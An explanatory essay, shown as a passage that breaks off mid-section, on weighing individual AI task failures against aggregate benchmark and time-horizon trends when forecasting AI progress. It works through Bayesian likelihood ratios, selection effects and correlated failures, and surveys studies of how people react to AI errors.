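# How to weigh individual task failures against aggregate trends when forecasting AI progress

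## What failures, benchmarks and trends are, and why they conflict

Forecasts of AI progress use both trends and individual failures as evidence. A trend is a rise, over months and years, in scores that pool many tasks. A failure is a case where a system gets a particular task wrong, often one that looks easy. In 2026 the two regularly conflict, because systems that help prove hard theorems still miscount things in photographs.

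For example, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. With a score of 65, it leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a single number that an independent testing firm computes from several tests (Voss, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*). Two weeks after the release, Google DeepMind published a test made of elementary questions (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. A child who can read could answer either question, but models from several companies get them wrong. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. A model answers each variant four times and gets credit for a family only if all sixteen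 answers are correct. Fable 5.2 got credit for 73.7% of families (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

A forecaster has to decide how to interpret the other 26%. The index may overestimate the model's ability, or the next release may fix these remaining failures. The question is how much a failure of this kind should change a forecast for the next few months or years when the trend across many tasks is firmly upward.

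### The basic terms

A *task failure* is a case in which an AI system does not complete a specific task it was given. This definition leaves open whether the system would fail again on a second try, whether a person would fail too, and how the task came to anyone's attention. The last point matters for the exam that Kelly and colleagues built. They started from errors that people had shared widely on social media, wrote new questions of the same kinds, and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required "shock value", meaning that the error had to look absurd beside the model's other abilities. Because the questions were selected for model errors, the exam's failure rates are weak evidence of how often models fail on ordinary requests. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal, while the best model,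 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8%.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare AI systems. An *aggregate trend* is the change over time in a score that combines many tasks or benchmarks. One such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research institute Epoch AI, can hide differences between kinds of tasks. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on the software engineering benchmarks alone Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. A combined score can also keep rising while performance on some of its tasks stays flat, which is one reason a trend and a failure can both be real.

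Benchmarks also *saturate*, meaning that the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, saturated when the leading models passed about 88%, according to Voss. Saturation depends as much on the scoring rule as on the questions. If Humanity's First Exam gives credit for succeeding at least once in four tries, twelve leading and cheaper models from three companies all score between 98.5% and 100%, which makes the test useless for ranking them. If it requires success on every try, the same models score between 18.6% and 92.4%.

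*Jaggedness* is unevenness of ability, so that a system does hard tasks and fails tasks that people find easier. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, and his co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023, as he recounts in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to put a number on it. For each task, take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. Call the result z, and clip extreme values so that one freakish strength does not swamp the rest. The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the z values across N tasks:

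J = √( (1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

Their worked example is only an illustration and has just two tasks, far too few to characterise a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, which gives J = 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above and 0.47 above, and J fell to 0.91. J measures how unevenly a model performs relative to people, so a model that was equally far below the human average on every task would have a J of zero.

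Finally, *elicitation* means the prompts, tools and settings that testers use to bring out what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, moved its tests to new software in January 2026 and compared five models on the same tasks under the old and new software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under the old software, although the models themselves had not changed. Humanity's First Exam gave its models no web search and no ability to run code, so it recorded how models fail without those tools. A product that can crop and enlarge a photograph might avoid some of those failures.

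### How a time horizon is computed

The *time horizon* is probably the best-known aggregate trend in AI. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which a model succeeds with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's version, which is calculated in four steps.

1. Time human experts. The team assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?), and a long one, speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-chip code, takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of them. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it.
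2. Run the model on every task, about eight times each, and mark each run as a success or a failure.
3. Fit a curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length: p = σ(β · (log h − log t)). Here p is the chance of success, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fit chooses h and β separately for each model, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
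4. Read off the 50% point. When t equals h the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. So h is the model's 50% time horizon.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. Using a larger suite of 228 tasks, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, though reanalyses differ on how much can be concluded from such figures. The estimate for any single model is imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that measuring the newest models is becoming even harder.

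The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than their absolute lengths. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the growth rate would stay the same and any given milestone would arrive about two years later, since a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings at seven months each. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* uses this calculation to defend long-range extrapolation.

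A single failure on a short task does not contradict the trend, because a model with a much longer 50% horizon is still expected to fail some short tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than those at 50%, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the ratio at about four. If the ratio is five, β is ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. A model with a ten-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and about 93% of half-hour tasks, failing about one half-hour task in fourteen. The 93% figure is uncertain, since METR did not have enough data to measure success rates such as 95% with confidence.

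Working time is also only one kind of difficulty. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that AI systems still fail some simple spatial puzzles that people solve in moments. A suite of software tasks will hardly reflect these failures.

### Four things a forecast may be about

People who disagree about a failure are often forecasting different things. The narrowest target is a benchmark score, such as the best model's score on a given index next June. For that forecast, a failure to count the coffee mugs hardly matters unless the index includes counting objects in pictures.

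A forecast may instead concern a general ability, such as visual perception, which any benchmark only samples. For such a forecast, one missed mug is weak evidence, but a cluster of similar misses is much stronger. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped far less with perception than with text. Earlier models also struggled with perception. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview and its contemporaries did badly on BabyVision, a set of 388 tasks such as following a line through a maze or counting hidden blocks.

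*Reliability* is how consistently a system succeeds when a task is repeated or varied. The five best models on Humanity's First Exam answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try, but averaged 85.8% when all sixteen answers in a family had to be right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% of wrong answers fell at random, it would get all sixteen right in only about 70% of families (0.978 to the sixteenth power), but it did so in 92.4%. So its errors are concentrated in a few families, where it errs repeatedly. A failure in one of those families is evidence that it may fail closely similar tasks, but little evidence about how it will do on others.

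Failures can also have economic effects out of proportion to their size. In One Useful Thing, Mollick describes a project in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews, exhaustive surveys of medical evidence, in two days instead of roughly twelve work-years. The system could not email researchers to ask for unpublished data. That gap and a similar one caused less than 1% of the errors and would go unnoticed on a benchmark, but they meant that a person had to stay on the job.

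High scores also don't establish how economically useful a model is. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and research planning, and the top models averaged 65%. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six newer or rival models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met Epoch's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those based on internal use. But customers pay fast-growing sums for systems that still fail in these ways, presumably because somebody catches the mistakes or the mistakes do little harm.

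### Three readings of a failure

Some forecasters trust the trend and expect most failures to go away. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, argues that benchmark and revenue growth have shifted the burden of proof onto anyone who expects human-level AI to be very far off. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, goes much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. On this view, jaggedness means that some abilities reach human level later than others. The writer Tomas Pueyo drew AI ability as a ragged shape that grows until even its dents lie outside the fixed range of human ability. These forecasters can also point to limits that people once predicted and later abandoned. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini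 was sure around 2021 that training a model to predict the next word would never yield more than a few coherent paragraphs. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, describes several such limits that models have since passed or partly passed. But he still expects some fundamental obstacle, though he admits he has no idea what it is.

Others read certain failures as signs of a structural limit that more training of the same kind will not remove. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, make natural variations of simple problems and treat failures on them as evidence that models generalise poorly. Allan (2026), in *New study reveals top AI models completely fail*, reported on models that failed badly on the Stroop test, in which a person must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different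 colour, and presented this as a possible barrier to human-level AI. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness a structural property of current architectures and scaling methods, which is a milder claim, since a structural weakness can still shrink. Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Schubert, criticised the trend itself, arguing that a curve is no basis for prediction without a causal account of why it should continue. Carlini asks anyone in this camp to commit now to a specific line that models will not cross, and to agree to change their mind if models cross it.

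Mollick uses failures differently, to find the *bottleneck*, a missing ability that holds back a whole job even when the other abilities are present. His advice is "don't watch the benchmarks. Watch the bottlenecks." He borrows an idea from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that the growth of electrical systems often stalled on one technical or social problem, a "reverse salient", and surged once engineers solved it. For example, models could summarise a document well for more than a year while their slides stayed dull, because they had to build each slide in code. Then Google's image generator became good enough to draw the whole slide as a picture. The ARC Prize Foundation similarly reviewed 160 runs of two models on its puzzle games and found three recurring kinds of error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Both models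 scored below 1%, though newer ones have scored far higher. By November 2026 Mollick thought the bottleneck had moved. Fable 5.2 built him an accurate but joyless website on a notoriously hard literature course, and did not notice the joylessness until he complained. This led Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, to conclude that the remaining gaps were in taste and judgment. METR's staff had a similar experience when they asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

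## How much one failure should change a forecast

A failure should change a forecast only if it was more likely in a future where progress stalls than in one where progress continues. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

Take two hypotheses about the coming year: AI progress continues on trend, or it stalls. A forecaster who gives the first 80% and the second 20% puts the odds of a stall at 20 to 80, or 0.25. An observation changes those odds as follows:

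new odds of a stall = old odds of a stall × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if progress has stalled, divided by its probability if progress is on trend. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A ratio of 4 would bring this forecaster's odds to even, since 0.25 × 4 = 1. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

The cases below use illustrative numbers and consider only two possible futures, although progress could slow by any amount. They are enough to show that the same wrong answer can justify almost no change to a forecast or a large one, depending on how it was found.

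### Three ways to come across a failure

Suppose that a model answers 95% of ordinary prompts correctly if progress is on trend, and 90% if it has stalled. Somebody tries 100 independent prompts and posts a failure online. The chance of at least one failure in 100 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, if progress is on trend, and 99.997% if it has stalled. The likelihood ratio is about 1.006, so a forecaster who put the chance of a stall at 20% should raise it to 20.1%. The failure is real, but it barely changes the forecast because somebody was almost certain to find one in either case.

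How much a wrong answer should change the forecast depends on how many right answers the searcher passed over to find it. The searcher didn't report how many of the 100 prompts the model failed. Exactly ten failures would have a likelihood ratio of about 7.9 and raise the chance of a stall to 66%, while exactly five would lower it to about 4.5%. If the forecaster had instead drawn one prompt at random and the model had failed it, the ratio would be 2 (10% divided by 5%).

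Failures noticed in ordinary work are harder to interpret. In *Opus 4.6's Simple Reasoning Errors in the Wild* (2026), a heavy user of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 describes one or possibly two recurring errors, noticed over a week, that a good high school student would spot immediately. The user takes them as evidence against a dramatic breakthrough in intelligence. This user wasn't looking for failures, and a recurring error is better evidence about reliability than one that happens once. But a week of heavy use involves a great many reasoning steps, and without a count of the correct ones, or the same count for the previous model, it is hard to tell which forecast the errors support. Published research on failures has a similar problem. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) collected published failures in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, which they call the first comprehensive survey of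 the subject, and found that failures persist even in seemingly simple scenarios. Such a survey helps identify the kinds of failure that exist, but it can't show how common they are, because researchers who look for failures publish the ones they find.

Now suppose that the forecaster picks a task and then waits for the next model. They expect it to succeed with probability 80% if progress is on trend and 30% if progress has stalled. (One way to get such numbers is an item response model, which estimates the ability of each system and the difficulty of each task together.) The model fails. Failure had a probability of 20% on trend and 70% in a stall, so it was 3.5 times as likely in a stall. The odds of a stall therefore rise from 0.25 to 0.875, and its probability from 20% to about 47%. One failure changes the forecast this much only because the forecaster chose the task and the two probabilities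 beforehand.

The third case is a failure that persists across releases. Suppose a known failure has a 50% chance of surviving each release if progress is on trend, and a 90% chance if progress has stalled. One release that leaves it unfixed has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favor of a stall. Three in a row have a ratio of 1.8³, or about 5.8, which raises the probability of a stall from 20% to 59%.

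| Observation | Probability on trend | Probability if stalled | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a stall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one failure in 100 prompts | 99.4% | 99.997% | 1.006 | 20.1% |
| Failure on one prompt drawn at random | 5% | 10% | 2 | 33% |
| Failure on a task chosen in advance | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 47% |
| Known failure survives three releases | 12.5% | 72.9% | 5.8 | 59% |

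Selection can also bias the evidence in the third case. If progress stays on trend, one failure in eight survives three releases. So if critics have published 50 unrelated failures, about six should remain after three releases even without a stall, and picking one of those six only repeats the search in the first case. The ratio of 5.8 applies only if the forecaster names the failure before the releases come out.

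A forecast is usually about a quantity, so the forecaster needs to convert the probability of a stall into an expected gain. Suppose a benchmark index would gain 12 points over the year on trend and 3 in a stall. The forecaster initially expects 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 3 = 10.2 points. That expectation stays at 10.2 after the failure that somebody searched for, but falls to 7.8 after the failure on the task chosen in advance, and to 6.7 after the failure that survived three releases. Even 6.7 points is more than half of the original expected gain.

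### Failures with one cause count once

Multiplying ratios is legitimate only when each observation adds new evidence. *The Carwash Test, Part II* asked chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away. The car has to be there, so walking is the wrong answer. Of 51 scored runs, 21 failed, 11 passed cleanly, and the rest fell in between. With thinking disabled, four GPT models, versions 5.2 to 5.5, gave the same wrong answer word for word, and a retest on a fresh account confirmed the result. The post concludes that these were not four independent failures of reasoning.

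A forecaster who gave each of the four a ratio of 3.5 would multiply the ratios to get 150 and put the chance of a stall at 97%. Counting the same evidence only once gives 47%. Counting it repeatedly is probably the easiest way to go badly wrong with Bayes' rule, because every step of the multiplication looks careful.

Benchmarks have the same weakness on a larger scale. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) notes that different models' results on prompts from one benchmark are often highly correlated, partly because the prompts have similar meanings. A hundred such prompts may hold much less information than a hundred unrelated ones, so a high score on near-duplicates is as inflated as a long list of similar failures.

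If a failure persists through three releases but the company never tried to fix it, the three results share one explanation, and the right ratio could be nearer 1.8 than 5.8. The same is true if the three releases are small updates of one underlying model.

A shared cause of failure can also be informative in itself. In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation tested reasoning systems from every major lab on a new puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, and all of them did very badly. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* took this as a strong sign that the systems shared limitations, and concluded that "we still need new ideas for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full breadth of human ability). The first inference seems right, and it is why the failures of several labs' systems should count as roughly one failure. It also means that a single discovery might remove a shared limitation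 from all of them. The second inference is harder to check. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8% on the benchmark, by ARC Prize's count, but people outside the labs can't easily tell whether that took new ideas or more of the old ones.

### Why success shows more than failure

Success at a task that is hard to pass by luck shows that a model can do it, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that something in the test prevented the model from using it.

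Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished competence from performance, a distinction Noam Chomsky made famous in the study of language. *Competence* is roughly what one can do under favourable conditions, as *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* puts it, and *performance* is what one actually does once other factors interfere. Someone whose view of a page is blocked can't read it, but they still know how to read. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. He argued that a score may not reflect underlying competence because testers give the task to people and to machines in different ways, according to the summary in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. The same paper cites Hu and Frank, who found that the side demands of a task can mask what a language model is able to do.

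Poor elicitation is the most common interference for language models. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (Sotala, 2025) gives a clear example, a sliding puzzle with six named tiles on a grid of nine squares. Kaj Sotala asked several models for the smallest number of moves from one arrangement to another. In the solution from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a tile vanished and then reappeared. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, although an online solver needed only 15. But when Sotala first asked Claude how to approach such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm. He then gave it the same tiles, and it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution.

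Under Bayes' rule, a success can be much stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. Suppose a model with the ability passes a test 70% of the time, because some prompts and settings make it fail, and a model without the ability passes 2% of the time. A success is then 35 times as likely if the model has the ability (70% against 2%), while a failure is only about 3.3 times as likely if the model lacks it (98% against 30%).

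The asymmetry depends on that 2%, though. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model without the ability passes 25% of the time by guessing, and the ratios become nearly equal, at 2.8 for a success and 2.5 for a failure. Memorisation has a similar effect, since a model may pass without being able to do anything new if the questions and answers were in its training data. So a success is stronger evidence than a failure only where luck and memorisation are unlikely to explain it.

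### Can a failure count if a later success would not?

The sliding puzzle was one of several failures Sotala listed. OpenAI's o1 kept losing at tic-tac-toe to the same trick within one conversation. Claude models kept asking several questions at a time after being told to ask exactly one. In a story Sotala was writing with Claude, a character left her jacket in a closet and later touched an item that was still in its pocket. Sotala found these failures surprising given everything else the models could do, and took them as strong evidence that current approaches would not reach AGI without new breakthroughs. He added that AI companies might well fix these particular failures after reading about them. If they did, he wrote, the later successes would be "zero evidence" that the models could reach AGI.

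His reason is that he suspects models often retrieve a stereotyped pattern that roughly fits the situation and apply it without checking whether it makes sense there. For example, a coach in the training data usually asks several questions at once, so the model does too, regardless of its instructions. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers my current AI progress models*, which cites his examples, describes the same impression as "sleepwalking", where the model seems to respond to a blend of similar problems from its training instead of the problem it was given. If that is right, more training on tic-tac-toe would fix the failures in that game but not the habit of applying patterns without checking them.

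On its face the position looks like having it both ways. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a seventeenth-century priest's account of witch trials in which a wicked life proved the accused guilty and so did a virtuous one, since witches pretend to be virtuous. Probability theory rules this out. A hypothesis H is true either together with an observation E or without it, so

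P(H) = P(H | E) · P(E) + P(H | not E) · P(not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, and it must equal the present belief. For the task chosen in advance, the forecaster put the overall chance of failure at 30% (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7). A failure would raise the chance of a stall to 46.7%, and a success would lower it to 8.6%. The weighted average is 0.3 × 46.7% + 0.7 × 8.6% = 20%, which matches the forecaster's present belief.

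A failure that somebody searched for is weak evidence because the search was very likely to find one. As Yudkowsky notes, a high chance of weak evidence in one direction has to balance a small chance of strong evidence in the other. A search through 100 prompts will almost certainly turn up a failure, which should barely move the forecast. Finding no failures would favour the trend by more than 200 to 1.

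The rule applies to Sotala's argument. Suppose someone assigns a 50% probability to the hypothesis that models lack some general ability, and a 40% probability to their failing a new puzzle. If a failure would raise the first probability to 80% and a success would leave it at 50%, its expected value after the test is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%, so it should have been 62% before the test. To stay consistent at 50%, the person would have to drop to 30% after a success.

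The argument holds up because the first test and the later one are different experiments. Nobody had trained the models specifically on Sotala's puzzles when he first tried them, so a success then would have counted against his view, and he could consistently say so. Once he had published the puzzles, the companies could train on them. Models with and without the missing ability would then both pass, so the likelihood ratio of a pass would be close to 1.

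How close depends on how likely the targeted fix is. Let q be the probability that a company trained on the published puzzles. Suppose that a model which has gained the general ability passes 95% of the time, that one which lacks it passes 95% of the time after targeted training, and that it passes 10% of the time without such training. The chance of a pass from a model that lacks the ability is then

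0.95q + 0.10(1 − q)

If q, the probability of a targeted fix, is 1, a pass is no evidence of the general ability, as Sotala claimed. If q is one half, a pass favours the general ability by 1.8 to 1, and somebody who was 80% sure the ability was missing should go down to 69%. If q is zero, the ratio is 9.5 to 1 and they should go down to 30%. "Zero evidence" is therefore too strong unless a targeted fix is nearly certain. It may be for a famous failure, but it is hard to imagine that anyone at an AI company trained a model on a question about a character's jacket pocket in an unpublished story.

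If both kinds of model would pass the published puzzles after targeted training, a forecaster can also learn little from a later failure on them, since it may only mean that nobody did that training. Someone who dismisses later successes on a list of failures therefore can't keep counting the remaining failures as evidence.

A better test uses fresh tasks of the same kind, written after the model's training ended. Sotala also predicted more broadly that models would keep earning impressive scores in mathematics, programming and logic, where a computer can generate and check examples, but would produce few novel results and generalise poorly outside those fields. Models now help to prove hard theorems, which counts against the part about novel results. The part about other fields is harder to settle, because it can be loosened into the claim that models will always have some puzzling deficiency.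 Almost no evidence could refute that claim, since enough searching will find a deficiency in any model or person.

GPT-4.5 disappointed Sotala, who took it as a sign that making models larger no longer improved generalisation much. He said he would take the idea that scaling could lead to AGI more seriously if larger models began to generalise better at the old rate again. He changed his mind much sooner about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He had given a 70% chance that they would leave the overall picture unchanged. In the discussion under the essay, a commenter argued that long reasoning training might supply the feedback that models had lacked. Sotala then worked out how a model might learn to check whether anything it had written was strange or contradictory, and cut his figure to 30% at most. Going from 70% to 30% changes the odds by a factor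 of 5.4, more than the factor of 3.5 from failing a task chosen in advance. Most of that change came without a new test result, so a plausible account of how the failures might go away can matter as much as the failures.

### Inability and unreliability look alike

The researcher Egg Syntax, who had earlier argued in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024) that how general language models are matters a great deal, raised a different objection in the same discussion. The failures might show that models can't generalise in a certain way, or that they do so unreliably and will improve at it along with everything else. He thought the evidence at the time allowed reasonable arguments for both.

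Several of the failures look like unreliability. Successive models had been getting better at keeping track of a game board or of who holds which object. People also find it hard to search through long sequences of moves without pen and paper. Egg Syntax pointed to the poor record of similar claims, including some of his own. He had picked the strongest concrete challenges to the generality of language models that he could find, and four months later models did much better on them. In his 2024 essay, he recalls that in 2020 some people in the field still argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals".

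Repeating the task helps to distinguish inability from bad luck, up to a point. If a model has a 30% chance of success on each try, it will fail eight times in a row only 5.8% of the time. If it can't do the task, eight failures are certain, so seeing them favours inability by a ratio of about 17 to 1. But if the true success rate is 5%, eight straight failures happen 66% of the time, and the ratio is only 1.5 to 1. It would take about 60 straight failures to make a 5% success rate look as unlikely as eight failures make a 30% rate look. This matters for forecasts because a model that succeeds one time in twenty may be starting to improve rapidly.

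It also helps to vary the problem. If a model solves one version of a simple problem and fails another that differs only in names or numbers, it has the steps but applies them unreliably. If it fails every version, it is more likely to lack the ability. Nezhurina and colleagues vary simple problems in this way. Their results are awkward for people who forecast from trends, because established scaling laws predict better generalisation as training grows and so give no reason to expect a persistent deficit on simple problems.

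Some of the difficulty is likely to remain. Test questions leak into training data, so reusing them on successive models stops being informative. Egg Syntax argued for randomised tests for this reason. He also knew of no principled way to decide what counts as new for a model trained on a large share of written human knowledge. Without one, it is difficult to tell whether a model fails to generalise or hasn't yet seen enough similar problems.

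### Do adversarial tests reveal more than benchmarks?

An adversarial test is designed to make a model fail. Fodor argued that adversarial tests and studies of models' internal workings reveal more about general ability than benchmark scores do, although the first case above might suggest that adversarial tests should carry almost no weight.

Fodor argues in part that benchmark scores have lost much of their meaning because developers train towards them, and Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. He compares this with coaching for an IQ test, which raises the score but makes it a worse predictor of anything else. In one study he cites, GPT-4 scored 65% on publicly available physics questions and 26% on newly generated ones. He also points out that few benchmarks come with evidence that a high score correlates with doing well at tasks people care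 about.

Adversarial tests make small changes that should hardly affect a model that understands the problem, so they can show whether it has learned the problem's structure or only its surface. On puzzles about what a person with a false belief will do, GPT-4 scored zero on two of five versions and nearly 100% on slightly different ones. Adding irrelevant information to arithmetic problems reduced ChatGPT's performance by 70%. Reordering multiple-choice answers changed accuracy by up to 25 percentage points.

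This is a good argument about what a model has learned, because it compares two versions of one task. Poor elicitation would probably lower scores on both versions, so it can't easily explain a gap between them. But the selection problem comes back if a researcher tries a hundred alterations and reports only the one that produced a gap. Researchers can avoid this by using rules to generate the altered versions automatically and reporting every result.

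The argument is much weaker as a guide to future progress. The models in those examples, GPT-4 and the early ChatGPT, would have relied on surface patterns whether or not progress was about to stall. A failure that is equally likely in both cases has a likelihood ratio of 1, however deep the flaw it exposes. It lowers the estimate of a model's current ability but doesn't change the forecast of how fast later models will improve.

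Scores on trick questions have also risen. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the first models had basically reached the human level on SimpleBench, a set of simple reasoning tasks. A year and a half earlier, models scored about half as well as people, even when they could do graduate-level mathematics. If adversarial tests measure real understanding better than ordinary benchmarks do, this rise should count for more than a similar rise on those benchmarks.

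By Fodor's reasoning, a well-known adversarial test becomes a benchmark like any other, and *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* itself warns that developers can optimise models for such tests in ways that don't carry over to other tasks. The most useful number is therefore probably the gap between a model's scores on a standard task and on a freshly altered version of it, measured again for each new model. If the gap narrows from release to release, models are learning more of the task's structure. If standard scores rise and the gap stays the same, the sceptics have a persistent failure they can specify in advance.

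### What makes a failure weighty

A failure deserves weight if the forecaster chose the task beforehand and the failure persists through releases that should have fixed it. When both conditions hold, their likelihood ratios multiply. If a model fails a task chosen in advance and the next three releases also fail it, the combined ratio is 3.5 × 5.8, or about 20, which raises the chance of a stall from 20% to 84%. That is about as far as a single task can reasonably move a forecast, and it assumes that each release was a real attempt to do better.

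The task should also be representative of what the forecast covers. Someone forecasting how well AI will do office work learns more from how it handles a randomly chosen invoice than from how it handles an extremely hard riddle, even if failing the riddle looks worse.

A failure should change a forecast more if a proposed mechanism predicted it, because the mechanism also predicts other failures. If models apply stereotyped patterns regardless of the situation, they should fail in unrelated areas where the usual pattern is wrong, such as coaching, fiction and board games, and succeed where it is right. A forecaster can write down five such places and then check them. If the models fail where the mechanism predicts, the forecaster has some reason to trust it. A mechanism proposed only after seeing the failures has not been tested this way.

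A failure matters more if many other tasks need the missing ability. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time. It finishes the whole job without an error about 67% of the time. If one step depends on something the model can do only half the time, the figure drops to 34%, and perfecting the other 19 steps would raise it only to 50%. Such a failure can lower a forecast of economic effects even when it is almost no evidence of a general stall (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

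Few failures have had as many of these features as the early results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the ARC Prize Foundation found three recurring kinds of error. The foundation fixed the tasks in advance. The games come with no instructions, so a player has to explore, form hypotheses and plan, as much other work also requires. The Decoder reported that people solved them with no prior knowledge. The failure lacked only persistence, since the benchmark came out in March 2026 and the failure did not last beyond that year.

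## Experiments on how people react to AI failures

Few people calculate a likelihood ratio when they see a chatbot make a mistake. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on what people do instead, and one experiment compared how much participants changed their beliefs with the change that Bayes' rule requires. Nearly all the participants in these experiments were ordinary users. Their reactions seem to depend partly on how strange a failure looks, although one large experiment found little evidence of this.

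Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied statistical algorithms that forecast more accurately than people did. Participants who had seen an algorithm perform became less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster, even if they had just seen it beat that forecaster. The paper attributes this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after the same mistake.

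That pattern does not appear in every experiment. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of eight successes and failures, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or a roll of the dice. Participants then decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Whether the record was good or bad affected their decisions most when they thought a human had produced it, less for AI, and least for dice. This result is in some tension with algorithm aversion, though Dietvorst and colleagues measured which forecaster people chose, while Herold and colleagues measured how strongly people responded to a record.

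### Judging AI by what people find hard

Neither study tested whether it matters which tasks the system fails. It clearly does when we judge people's ability. Suppose a strong student fails an easy question 1% of the time and a weak student fails it 10% of the time, while on a hard question they fail 60% and 90% of the time. Failing the easy question is then 10 to 1 evidence that a student is weak, but failing the hard one is only 1.5 to 1 evidence.

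Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people apply the same reasoning to AI, where it may not hold. They call this human projection, and model it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

The parameter λ measures how much people rely on what is hard for humans when judging what is hard for the AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (they assume every task is as hard for the AI as it is for a person).

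To test this, they needed tasks on which the assumption is wrong. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. Then they gave the questions to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right. It failed about as often on questions people found easy as on those they found hard, so on this set, failing an easy question was no worse a sign than failing a hard one.

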